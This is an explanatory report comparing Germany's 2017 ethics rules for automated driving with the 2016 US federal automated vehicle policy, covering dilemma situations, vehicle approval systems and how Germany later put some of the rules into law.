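# Germany's ethics rules for automated driving compared with US federal automated vehicle policy

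## The two documents and the regulators behind them

An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving, at least under defined conditions. Its programmers have to decide in advance how the vehicle will behave in traffic, including in the rare case where every available manoeuvre would hurt somebody. In 2016 and 2017, the United States and Germany addressed this problem in official documents. The United States asked manufacturers to address the ethics of their vehicles' behaviour themselves and to report on it. Germany appointed a panel of experts, who wrote 20 rules on what manufacturers may and may not program such vehicles to do.

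The U.S. Department of Transportation and its vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (the 2016 Policy) on 20 September 2016. The German document is the June 2017 report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (the Commission). Its English edition is *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), from the federal transport ministry of the time (BMVI).

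Neither text was law when it appeared. The American department wrote that its guidance to manufacturers "is not mandatory" and that it did not intend the states to turn it into legal requirements. The Commission was asked to draw up guidelines and had no power to legislate. Two months after its report, the German federal government sent parliament an action plan that promised binding rules for programmers but did not yet set them (Bundesregierung, 2017).

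### Levels of automation and dilemma situations

The 2016 Policy bases its definitions on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. At Level 1 the vehicle sometimes helps with part of the task, and at Level 2 it carries out some parts by itself while the human keeps watching the road. From Level 3 upwards the system watches the road, but a Level 3 driver must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to take over, but the system works only in certain places and conditions. A Level 5 system could drive wherever and whenever a human could. The department drew its main line between Levels 2 and 3 and used the term "highly automated vehicle" for Level 3 and above. The Commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5.

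Most of this had not happened yet in 2016. By March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), Level 3 was available in a few private cars, and Level 4 vehicles were operating as taxis in cities such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta. Nobody had deployed Level 5.

Both documents use the term "dilemma situation", which means a situation in which a vehicle can avoid one harm only by causing another. The American example is a conflict between the safety of one car's occupants and the safety of another's. The Commission used a starker case. A car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead, and the only way to spare them is to go over the cliff with the driver inside. A human driver would react within a moment and only for himself. The dilemma, an old classroom puzzle, becomes a possible subject for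 regulation because a programmer or a learning algorithm has fixed an automated driving system's response beforehand, in general terms, for people the programmer will never meet.

The BMVI report admits that no vehicle of 2017 had the information to forecast reliably who would suffer what harm in a crash, "at least not in the shape assumed in the text book case". The Commission judged such cases anyway, with future vehicles in mind, and remarked that in such a fast-moving field ethical judgements of this kind tend to be too limited rather than too far-reaching.

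### Self-certification and type approval

The two governments had very different powers over new cars. In the United States, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns. The manufacturer declares that its own vehicle meets them, and no official checks the car before it goes on sale. Congress established this system, called self-certification, in the vehicle safety act of 1966.

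NHTSA checks vehicles after they go on sale. It buys new ones from dealers so that it tests the same product the public gets. It cannot test every model against every standard each year, so it picks those where it sees the greatest risk. If it finds that a vehicle breaks a standard, or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it can order a recall. Its power over defects matters most for new technology, because it applies even where no standard exists. The Congressional Research Service reports that investigations generally take 4 to 18 months. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact.

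A car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals that meets the existing standards can be sold with an automated driving system, and in 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledged that no specific federal legal barrier prevented this. A manufacturer needs NHTSA's permission only if the vehicle departs from the standards, for instance by leaving out the steering wheel. It can then apply for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026 NHTSA had granted one exemption of this kind to an automated vehicle company and was considering a second. Most Level 4 fleets avoid the procedure by keeping the conventional controls, so NHTSA rarely rules on a design in advance.

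European countries use type approval, in which a manufacturer submits a vehicle type to an authority that must approve it before anyone may sell it. According to *UNECE*, a page on the European information site Connected Automated Driving, the authority or a technical service it has authorised controls the tests. They cover areas including braking, lighting, crash performance, noise and emissions. The United Nations has two separate agreements on vehicle rules, from 1958 and 1998, to accommodate the two models.

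Self-certification can be as strict as type approval. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, describes type approval as "verify-but-trust" and the American approach as "trust-but-verify". It argues that a company will design well above the legal minimum if it bears the whole responsibility and knows that NHTSA may take any new car from a dealer's lot to test. It adds that many manufacturers find the American system harder to satisfy. The council has an interest in that conclusion, but its argument is reasonable for brakes or seat belts, because both systems have a measurable standard and a car that doesn't meet it will fail whether it is tested before or after sale.

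Type approval lets a government enforce an ethical demand, such as a ban on vehicles selecting their victims by age, before anyone is hurt. An official can require the manufacturer to document its decision rules and can refuse approval until the documentation is satisfactory. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards, which contain nothing about choosing between victims. NHTSA could act later, but it would need to show a violation of a standard or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. A decision rule that moves harm from one person to another without adding to the total does not obviously count as either. Dilemma situations are also rare, so such a rule could be in thousands of cars for years before a crash exposed it.

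The Commission wrote with Europe's system of approving vehicles before sale in mind. Its central safety demand is that the state license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the report calls a positive balance of risks. Rule 3 adds that "driving systems thus need official licensing and monitoring". Such a requirement was familiar in Germany, but imposing it in the United States would have required an act of Congress.

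The US Department of Transportation's 2016 Policy discusses at length whether NHTSA should gain the power to approve vehicles in advance, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with aircraft autopilots. Full approval would have required two new statutory provisions, one banning the sale of unapproved automated vehicles and another setting up a procedure for judging them. Under a hybrid version, companies would have certified whatever the existing standards covered, and NHTSA would have approved the rest. The department saw practical problems with both. NHTSA would at first have no objective measures and would have to rely on engineering judgement. The FAA also pointed out that it deals with a few manufacturers and rarely with an entirely new airliner, while carmakers bring out models every year. The department put the idea to the public without endorsing any of it.

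This contrast needs qualifying on both sides. Type approval gives an official the opportunity to check a vehicle, but the official also needs a test to apply, and a rule such as "protect human life first" is not yet a test. The Commission saw this problem and proposed that a neutral body collect difficult traffic scenarios in a central catalogue and develop general standards from them, possibly with acceptance tests. In the US, the department believed that NHTSA could introduce many advance reporting duties without a new statute. The 2016 Policy included a voluntary version, the safety assessment letter, in which a company would tell NHTSA how it had dealt with 15 areas, including ethical considerations. NHTSA could therefore have made such reports mandatory, though this would not have given it the power to refuse a vehicle.

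The difference persists ten years later. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, published by the law firm Sidley in March 2026, noted that the European Union had adopted an extensive regulation on automated driving systems and that the United States had none at federal level. A draft UN regulation would give countries of both kinds a common baseline.

### Who wrote the two texts

The American document was written by a regulator, NHTSA, after talks with industry, state governments, safety advocates and others. NHTSA is responsible for reducing deaths and injuries on US roads, where about 35,000 people died in 2015. The agency said it issued guidance instead of a binding rule partly because guidance was faster. According to its *Request for Comment on "Federal Automated Vehicles Policy"* (2016), guidance also avoided the danger that "premature, static regulatory requirements" would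 hold back a technology that was still developing.

The 2016 Policy has four parts:

- **Guidance for manufacturers** on the design, development and testing of automated vehicles before sale. It covers the 15 areas of the safety assessment letter, and the ethics item is one of them.
- **A model policy for the states**, which keep their responsibility for licensing, registration, traffic law, insurance and liability. The aim was to spare companies from building 50 versions of one car.
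- **An account of NHTSA's existing tools**, namely interpretations of current rules, exemptions, new rules and enforcement. NHTSA also promised quicker answers, within 60 days for a simple question of interpretation.
- **A list of powers that NHTSA might seek**, including the advance approval described above.

Ethics takes up little more than a page of the US federal policy, which is over 100 pages long. It is one item on a checklist, between compliance with traffic laws and the description of where a system can operate.

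NHTSA sought public comment only after publishing the 2016 Policy. It opened a 60-day comment period, planned public meetings and workshops, and promised to revise the text within a year and regularly after that. The White House's *Encouraging the Safe and Responsible Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, a fact sheet from the day before the release, said the agency wanted opinions on advance approval in particular. NHTSA later drew on the comments for the 2017 guidance, which replaced the 2016 Policy after a year.

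Germany went to outside experts first. Alexander Dobrindt, the transport minister, appointed the Commission in July 2016, according to Luetge's *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a commentary by one of its members. It held its first meeting on 30 September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, took the chair. The other 13 members were:

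- three more lawyers: the criminal law professor Eric Hilgendorf, the public and internet law professor Dirk Heckmann and the former federal prosecutor Kay Nehm;
- the philosopher Matthias Lutz-Bachmann and the business ethicist Christoph Luetge;
- Manfred Broy, Henning Kagermann and Armin Grunwald, from computing, engineering and technology assessment;
- Anton Losinger, auxiliary bishop of Augsburg;
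- Klaus Müller of the federation of consumer organisations and August Markl, president of the motorists' club ADAC;
- Renata Jungo Brüngger, a member of Daimler's board of management, and Ulrich Eichhorn, head of research and development at Volkswagen.

Two large carmakers thus helped write ethical rules for their own future products. The BMVI report describes the Commission's work as independent and free, and with two of 14 votes the carmakers could have passed little that the other members opposed. The lack of any member from a pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation is perhaps more noticeable, since the president of a motorists' club was a member and Rule 5 calls for driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

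The members divided their work among five working groups. Hilgendorf led the group on unavoidable harm, which covered dilemma situations. Heckmann led the group on data, Grunwald the one on human-machine interaction, Lutz-Bachmann the one on ethical questions beyond road traffic, and Kagermann the one on responsibility for software and infrastructure. The full Commission met five times at the ministry in Berlin. In January 2017 it heard nine outside speakers, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin on dilemma situations and the technical director of the carmakers' association. On another occasion, the members rode in test vehicles from several manufacturers. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the report on 20 June 2017, less than nine months after the first meeting.

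Luetge considered the procedure nearly unique because he knew of few cases, if any, in which independent experts had written a broad ethics code before automated driving was regulated.

The record does not support the idea that the Commission was responding to the 2016 Policy. The Commission first met ten days after the Policy came out, but Dobrindt had appointed its members two months before the Policy was public. The Commission's bibliography has 29 entries, mostly works of philosophy, law and engineering. It includes American researchers such as Noah Goodall and Patrick Lin, who had been writing about the ethics of automated crashes for some years, but no US policy document. Members may still have read the Policy, but nothing in the Commission's rules describes them as a reply to it.

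## What each text says when harms conflict

Five of the 20 rules from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) cover what an automated vehicle may do when it cannot avoid harming someone, and how to prevent such situations.

- **Rule 2** makes licensing depend on the positive balance of risks described above.
- **Rule 5** requires makers to design vehicles so that dilemma situations do not arise. Among the means are better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people at risk, "intelligent" roads, and keeping vehicles to traffic they can cope with.
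- **Rule 7** puts human life first. If a vehicle can prevent injury to a person by damaging property or harming an animal, its makers must program it to do so, as far as the technology allows.
- **Rule 8** concerns the choice between one human life and another. The Commission held that this depends on the particular situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. Nobody can standardise such a choice, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
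- **Rule 9** prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Finally, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

The other rules mostly concern different matters. Rules 1, 3, 4 and 6 cover the purpose of the technology and the state's responsibility for it, and Rule 6 expresses doubt about any legal duty to use it. Rules 10 and 11 shift liability from drivers towards manufacturers and operators. Rule 12 covers public information, and Rules 13 to 15 cover surveillance, hacking and control over data. Under Rules 16 and 17, it must always be clear who is driving, and sudden handovers should almost never be necessary. Rule 18 limits systems that keep learning on the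 road, Rule 19 requires a vehicle to reach a safe condition by itself in an emergency, and Rule 20 adds automated driving to driving lessons.

Rule 5 is hard to apply as written. *What should AI see?* (2022), a paper on how a vehicle's perception system should weigh its errors, criticises the phrases "practically possible" and "as little risk as possible" as ambiguous. A vehicle that posed as little risk as possible would hardly move. The paper points out that nobody would introduce such an impractical vehicle, so it could not produce the safety gain that Rule 2 requires. Rule 5 must therefore allow some risk, but the Commission gave no figure.

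The Commission had doubts about Rule 7 because damage to property can cause an oil spill from a road tanker or a power failure across a city region, and either could injure people later. To minimise injuries properly, a vehicle would have to estimate these consequences. The Commission chose the simple rule anyway because it was feasible and would prevent the most harm in most cases. This is a sensible reason for a rule of thumb, but it fits badly with the "unconditional priority" that the report gives to human life one paragraph later.

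### The judgment on hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting victims follows reasoning from German constitutional law. Germany passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005 after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a January 2003 incident in which an armed man hijacked an aircraft and threatened to fly it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that somebody intended to use against human lives, if nothing else would stop it. Six frequent flyers challenged the section, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void.

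One ground was that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in such an emergency. The other ground was human dignity. The passengers and crew would die "as a means to save others", so the state would be treating them as objects. The court rejected several defences of the law:

- The idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down was "an entirely preposterous fiction".
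- It made no difference that the passengers were probably doomed anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it is left. The minister could also seldom be sure that they were doomed.
- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but may do so only by constitutional means.

The court found that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, since they had created the danger and could end it. It did not decide whether someone who shot down a passenger plane anyway would be criminally liable.

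Rule 8 draws a similar distinction. A driver who kills one person to save several people acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A judge can reach that verdict afterwards by considering the circumstances, but a programmer can't turn it into a general instruction beforehand. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Luetge, 2022) concludes that the Commission's rules largely reflect the court's positions. The Commission conceded that the judgment is controversial among lawyers and philosophers, but wanted lawmakers to follow it.

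### The equal-risk argument

The Commission argued that, even under the judgment, programming a vehicle to minimise casualties could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced every road user's risk in equal measure. It reasoned that a programmer works long before any crash, when nobody knows who will be hurt, so such programming would at that stage be in everyone's interest, including that of people who later die from it. The Commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can name in advance but lowers the general risk.

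Suppose, for example, that a town has one million road users, and that thirty times a year an automated vehicle that cannot stop must either kill two people in its lane or swerve and kill one person on the pavement. Always swerving, rather than always staying in lane, would reduce deaths from 60 a year to 30. If everybody is equally likely to be in any of the three positions, each person's yearly risk of being killed this way would fall from 60 in a million to 30 in a million, so everybody has reason in advance to prefer swerving.

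Suppose that 200,000 of these people walk a lot but rarely step into the road. They make up 24 of the 30 people on the pavement each year, but only 6 of the 60 in the lane.

| Yearly risk of death (invented figures) | Vehicles stay in lane | Vehicles swerve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everybody, if all are equally exposed | 60 in a million | 30 in a million |
| The 200,000 frequent walkers | 30 in a million | 120 in a million |
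| The other 800,000 | 67.5 in a million | 7.5 in a million |

Swerving still halves the number of deaths, but it quadruples the walkers' risk, so the argument that swerving is in everybody's interest no longer applies to them. The programmer could have known about the higher risk from traffic statistics. Doctors handle the same problem in vaccination by exempting patients whom the vaccine would clearly endanger.

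The Commission's condition is also stricter than its own reasoning requires. "In equal measure" would exclude a program that lowered the pedestrians' risk a little and everyone else's a lot, though nobody would be worse off. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude almost every program, because real traffic never spreads risk evenly.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) offers an alternative based on John Rawls's theory of justice. Every road user has a right to as much safety as is compatible with the safety of others, and any differences should favour those most at risk. In an unavoidable collision, the expected harm should ideally be equal for everyone involved. If this principle is applied to the whole invented town instead of a single collision, vehicles should swerve in a quarter of cases, which would give walkers and non-walkers the same risk of 52.5 in a million. However, this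 saves seven or eight lives a year instead of 30, and walkers are still worse off than if vehicles never swerved.

### Is Rule 9 consistent?

The equal-risk argument may also justify measures that German constitutional law forbids. When the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, it didn't know who would be on a hijacked plane either. Most people fly occasionally and spend far more time on the ground, so the power to shoot down hijacked aircraft might have lowered almost everyone's risk in advance. The Federal Constitutional Court still found that power incompatible with human dignity.

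Commission member Christoph Luetge answered a similar question in TUM's interview *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. He said that the plane contains real people whom we can identify, whereas general programming reduces casualties without anyone knowing or classifying the victims beforehand. This fairly describes the programmer's position, but it is less convincing for the vehicle, which reacts to particular people in front of its sensors.

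Probability may offer a better distinction. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, the lawyer Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) notes that crash software would work with estimates, such as a 55% chance that a pedestrian on the pavement dies, rather than with certain deaths. She also denies that deciding such matters in advance violates dignity in itself. German law already makes such decisions in advance when it allocates donor organs or lets police kill an attacker to save a hostage. In her view, the criteria matter and must respect everyone's equal right to life.

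The Commission backed away from its argument in the next paragraph of its report. It refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classified any killing by an automated vehicle as wrong. It added that the answer might differ if several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them to save, since it then seemed reasonable to require the action that kills the fewest people. The members could not reach a consensus on this and recommended further study. According to the similarly cautious summary of Rule 9 in a paper for the Bundestag, programming to reduce casualties "could" be justifiable under narrow conditions.

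Rule 9 can be read consistently if a vehicle may not steer towards somebody who was safe in order to save others, but its software may aim for fewer and lighter injuries among people the vehicle already endangers. Luetge's interview supports the point about severity, since he would rather have a car graze several people than kill one. But the rule does not state this reading, and engineers have reached other conclusions. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), the rules prohibit risk assessments based on dilemma situations, including one that Geisslinger and colleagues had proposed. *What should AI see?* applies the ban to machine vision, where designers must decide how serious each kind of recognition error is, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a post. The paper argues that Rule 9 forbids them to base these judgments on choices between individual victims.

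Von Ungern-Sternberg supports the ban on using personal features to choose between victims, but she would let software use age and sex to predict how badly a crash will hurt somebody. She cites figures for drivers in which a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Software that ignored these differences would underestimate the danger to women and older people. Taking them into account would mean deciding against men and the young more often, which she accepts because she puts preventing deaths first. Rule 9 bans "any distinction" based on personal features, so its wording seems to exclude her solution.

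The last part of the rule is hard to apply to the Commission's own example of the car on the hillside. The Commission held that nobody may oblige a driver to die for others, but also that people involved in the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not. It did not define who counts as involved, but children playing in the road are presumably not. In a similar case, Luetge says that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as effectively as possible. If braking is not enough, the car hits the child, and the programmer has still determined the outcome without choosing a victim.

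### Item 11 of the 2016 Policy

The U.S. Department of Transportation began item 11 of its guidance by warning that a vehicle's programming can contain an ethical rule that nobody intended. For example, a car that always brakes in its lane has a rule about whom to hit, even if its makers never discussed one. The department wanted manufacturers to address such situations with regulators and other interested groups, so that these decisions would be made "consciously and intentionally".

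According to item 11, most drivers want safety, mobility and legality, and they can usually have all three. In the department's everyday example of a conflict, a double-parked vehicle blocks one lane of a two-lane road with a double yellow line, which most states forbid drivers to cross. The car can wait, which is legal and avoids oncoming traffic but may leave it stuck for some time, or it can get past by crossing the line, which is illegal and risky. The department noted only that the outcome would depend on the programmed decision rules, or even on settings chosen by an occupant.

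Item 10, on traffic law, goes a little further. Human drivers sometimes break a rule briefly for safety, for instance to pass a broken-down vehicle, and the department expected automated vehicles to handle such events safely. It wanted manufacturers to have these cases independently assessed and tested, and suggested recording data to prove that the vehicle had acted for safety.

One short paragraph of item 11 covers conflicts between people, such as the occupants of two cars. The department observed that the programming will strongly influence what happens to each person in such a conflict. It ranked no harm above another, but asked for solutions that were "broadly acceptable" and took account of the consequences for others. It thought it important to consider whether vehicles should have to follow particular decision rules, but did not decide. In a note, the department explained that it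 wanted only to raise the topic of ethics.

Item 11 is stronger on everyday driving, where ethical choices are far more common than in crashes. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that a vehicle distributes risk whenever it chooses its distance from a cyclist or a truck. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of an automated vehicle that cuts in front of a slower one. The automated vehicle may calculate that the manoeuvre is safe while the people in the slower car feel in danger. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports interviews with experts, one of whom wanted pedestrians and vehicle occupants to be considered equally. The German rules contain little about these everyday choices. Rule 5 calls for defensive driving that protects vulnerable road users, but none of the 20 rules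 covers cases where a vehicle has a good reason to break a traffic law.

### One case under both texts

In the earlier case from the invented town, a car cannot stop and must hit either two people in its lane or one on the pavement.

Under the German rules, the makers should have done everything practicable to prevent this situation. If the car can hit a fence instead without injuring anybody, Rule 7 requires it to do so. If it can't, Rule 9 forbids it to consider the age of the person on the pavement. The ban on offsetting victims also counts against swerving, because that person has little to do with the risk and would be in no danger unless the car swerved. The most likely German answer is therefore to brake hard and stay in lane, even though two people may die instead of one.

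This answer is not certain. If swerving lowered everybody's risk equally, the Commission's argument would support swerving. If the car is already skidding and will hit either the pair or the single person, all three are in danger from the start, which is close to the situation on which the Commission could not agree.

Item 11 does not specify whether the car should stay or swerve. A manufacturer could program either response and comply, provided it made the choice deliberately, considered all three people and developed the rule openly. The item does not expressly forbid using age, although a rule that used age might not be broadly acceptable.

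The American department thus asked for a deliberate decision rule where the Commission doubted that anybody could write a satisfactory one. *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate*, an American commentary on the German report from the Eno Center for Transportation, agreed with the Commission. It read the report as saying that neither code nor regulation can standardise such choices, and it considered programming an answer futile even if ethicists found one. But if the maker writes no rule for a car that cannot stop, the car's ordinary braking and steering software will determine who is hit, and the maker should at least know what that software will do, as item 11 says. A deliberate choice can still be a bad one, however. Rule 9 would exclude some of the worst choices, such as aiming at the oldest person, and item 11 offers no comparable protection.

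### Openness and outside review

Both texts call for openness, though at different stages. Under Rule 12, guidance for programming automated vehicles should be as transparent as possible, and a suitable independent body should review it. In Rule 8, the Commission recommended that an independent public agency, such as a federal bureau for investigating accidents with automated vehicles, systematically draw lessons from experience. These rules give experts the main role in reviewing the general guidance and studying what goes wrong.

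Under item 11, manufacturers were to develop their algorithms "transparently", with input from federal and state regulators and from the drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users whom the vehicles might injure. The Commission's rules have no equivalent, since Rule 12 entitles the public to information but not to a part in the decision. However, item 11 does not assign anyone to check the result. The manufacturer would describe its approach in the voluntary safety assessment letter to NHTSA, and the request for independent assessment in item 10 covers only departures from traffic law. Neither text clearly obliges a manufacturer to publish the decision rules of a particular car, so a pedestrian might have no way to find out what that car would do.

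## How the German rules partly became law

The Commission's rules were not legally binding when they appeared on 20 June 2017. The main provisions of an amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act that permitted automated driving took effect the next day, according to parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages. Parliament had approved the amendment before the Commission's report came out, so it was not a result of the report. The Bundestag passed it on 30 March and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved it on 12 May, according to the reinsurer Gen Re.

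The amendment covers Level 3 cars and lets their drivers turn their attention away from traffic. The system must give drivers enough time to respond when it asks them to take over, a requirement similar to Rule 17 on sudden handovers. The amendment doesn't address dilemma situations, and parliament has not since added rules on them for Level 3 cars. The ethical clauses that Germany enacted later don't apply when a Level 3 car has to brake or swerve before its driver has taken over.

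The federal cabinet's action plan of August 2017 promised binding rules for programmers, but parliament did not pass any until 2021. The federal government drafted the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. The Bundestag approved the draft with some changes on 20 May 2021 as the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), known as the Act on Autonomous Driving. It added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. These let Level 4 vehicles travel without a driver, but only in operating areas that an authority has approved.

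### The ethical clauses in section 1e(2)

The ethical clauses take up a few lines in a list of ten technical requirements. According to the official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), a vehicle must obey traffic law by itself and have an accident-avoidance system that:

- (a) aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) considers the importance of the different legal interests at stake if it cannot avoid harming one or another of them, and gives the protection of human life the highest priority;
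- (c) applies "no further weighting" by personal features if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

"Legal interests" are the things the law protects, such as life, health and property. Clause (b) corresponds to Rule 7 but is slightly looser. Rule 7 puts avoiding any injury to a person ahead of avoiding damage to property or animals, while the Act expressly ranks only human life. If a vehicle must either break somebody's arm or wreck a parked car, its makers have to infer that health is more important than property. That inference is easy, and the looser wording may even help with the Commission's example of the road tanker, because it lets makers rank some property above other property.

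Clause (c) adopts a narrower version of Rule 9's ban on distinctions based on personal features. It applies only when lives are in danger, so it does not cover a choice between bruising an old man and bruising a young one. It also forbids only weighting, whereas Rule 9 forbids any distinction. A manufacturer that used age and sex to predict injuries, as von Ungern-Sternberg proposes, could therefore argue that a prediction is not a weighting. This argument is not very strong, because a car that predicted an old woman was more likely to die would still steer towards somebody else.

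The Act omits the ban on offsetting victims and the sentence about people who have no part in creating the risk. In the earlier case of two people in the lane and one on the pavement, clause (a) alone would favour swerving, because that would reduce harm. The objection to swerving must come from the constitution and the judgment on hijacked aircraft.

The implementing ordinance of June 2022 fills part of this gap. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a vehicle must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. If another car cuts in and a crash is unavoidable, the vehicle must brake to lose as much speed as possible, and may swerve only within the same limits. This suggests that a vehicle should normally brake and stay in its lane, which was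 also the most likely answer under the Commission's rules.

The ordinance also prohibits a vehicle from ranking other people's protection below its occupants' when it can save the occupants' lives only by endangering those people. A manufacturer therefore cannot sell a car on the promise that it will always save its passengers. Rule 9 is stricter because it forbids sacrificing uninvolved people, while the ordinance's equal ranking could still allow a vehicle to sacrifice them to save a larger number.

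Finally, the ordinance requires a vehicle to weigh the risks to all affected legal interests before it chooses a manoeuvre. German law therefore now requires some weighing of risks, within the limits of section 1e(2), even if *Risk Management Core* is right that the Commission's rules prohibit such assessments in dilemma situations.

### When a vehicle can continue only by breaking the law

Unlike the Commission's rules, the Act covers the case where a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic law. The vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition, which means stopping in the safest place available and turning on its hazard lights. It then proposes manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person who can approve them remotely, and sends data about the situation.

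In the American example of the double-parked vehicle and the double yellow line, a German car would stop, propose driving around the obstacle and wait. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre once there is enough data to judge it, provided it poses no danger to traffic. The car then carries it out by itself. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out.

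The ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering or technical qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. Before the vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate why it stopped and document the result.

Germany thus gives a person a decision that the American department had left to programming or settings. This is feasible because the car is stationary, so the person has time to think. But a fleet operator in a city full of delivery vans may need many qualified people to deal with ordinary obstacles. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, proposes also allowing companies to act as technical supervisors, with clearly assigned roles for their staff. This would make large fleets easier to run, but it could make it harder to establish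 who decided that a car should cross the line.

### What the authority checks

The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's federal motor transport authority, grants the operating permit for a Level 4 vehicle. Another authority, usually at state level, approves the roads on which the vehicle may drive. Under the ordinance, the manufacturer must give the KBA:

- a declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements and will still do so as its parts age;
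- an operating manual and a description of how the vehicle functions;
- a safety concept with an analysis of hazards, and another for IT security;
- a catalogue of test scenarios;
- evidence that the vehicle can handle conditions that tests cannot reproduce.

The KBA examines these documents or has a technical service do so. The vehicle must also pass tests in real traffic, supplemented by simulations and manoeuvres on a test track. The KBA must approve any later change to the vehicle before use. When it monitors vehicles on the market, manufacturers must give it access to software and algorithms on request, so officials can read a decision rule instead of inferring it from crashes.

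Rule 2's positive balance of risks appears in the ordinance as a requirement for the test cases, which must be able to prove that the vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people. The ordinance does not specify how much safer, or whether the comparison is with average or careful drivers.

For ordinary driving, the ordinance contains precise pass criteria. For example, a vehicle must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if the time to impact is at least

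closing speed ÷ (2 × braking deceleration) + 0.25 seconds.

The quarter of a second allows for the system's reaction and the build-up of braking force. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the standard deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the threshold is 13.9 ÷ 12 + 0.25, or about 1.4 seconds. This gives "unavoidable" a numerical definition, at least for this kind of crash, because the ordinance no longer assumes that the vehicle can avoid a collision if the other car leaves less time than that.

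It contains no such criterion for the ethical clauses. It does not describe a test with two possible victims or explain how an examiner would recognise a forbidden weighting. It does oblige testers to check every relevant requirement at least in simulation, so they should be simulating a conflict between occupants and people outside the vehicle. However, the KBA selects its scenarios from the manufacturer's catalogue, whereas the Commission had wanted a neutral body to compile a central one.

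The ordinance doesn't require a test for clause (c), though one would not be hard to design. An examiner could run the same simulated crash twice, swapping the positions of a child and an old man the second time, and see whether the vehicle's path changes.

### Which rules became law

The table covers the Level 4 vehicles to which the Act and the ordinance apply.

| Commission's rule | Status | Provision in the Act or the ordinance |
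| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 2: less harm than human driving | Enacted | Tests must be able to prove greater safety, but there is no figure |
| Rule 7: people before property and animals | Enacted | Human life has the highest priority |
| Rule 8: independent public agency to learn from accidents | Left out | The KBA may collect data and share non-personal data with researchers |
| Rule 9: no distinction by personal features | Partly enacted | No weighting by personal features when lives are in danger |
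| Rule 9: no offsetting of victims | Left out | No provision on numbers of victims |
| Rule 9: no sacrifice of uninvolved people | Partly enacted | Outsiders may not rank below occupants |
| Rule 15: keepers and users control their data | Partly enacted | The keeper can choose settings for storing and sending data, but must store 13 kinds of data |
| Rule 19: safe condition in an emergency | Enacted | The vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself |

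The KBA is a weak substitute for the agency in Rule 8 because it grants the permits, so after a fatal crash it might have to criticise its own decision. The Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store its speed, acceleration, software version and similar details after accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. But the Act does not list what the vehicle recognised around it or which manoeuvres it rejected, so these records alone may not explain why it hit one person and not another.

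### Questions that the Act leaves open

Kriebitz and colleagues, one of whom had been a member of the Commission, criticised the Act in April 2022 for treating unavoidable crashes in less detail than the Commission's rules do. They pointed out that the Act does not define "personal features". Age and body size presumably count, but it is unclear whether breaking a traffic rule does. If a vehicle has to hit either a jaywalker or a pedestrian who is obeying the law, the Act does not say whether the vehicle may take that difference into account.

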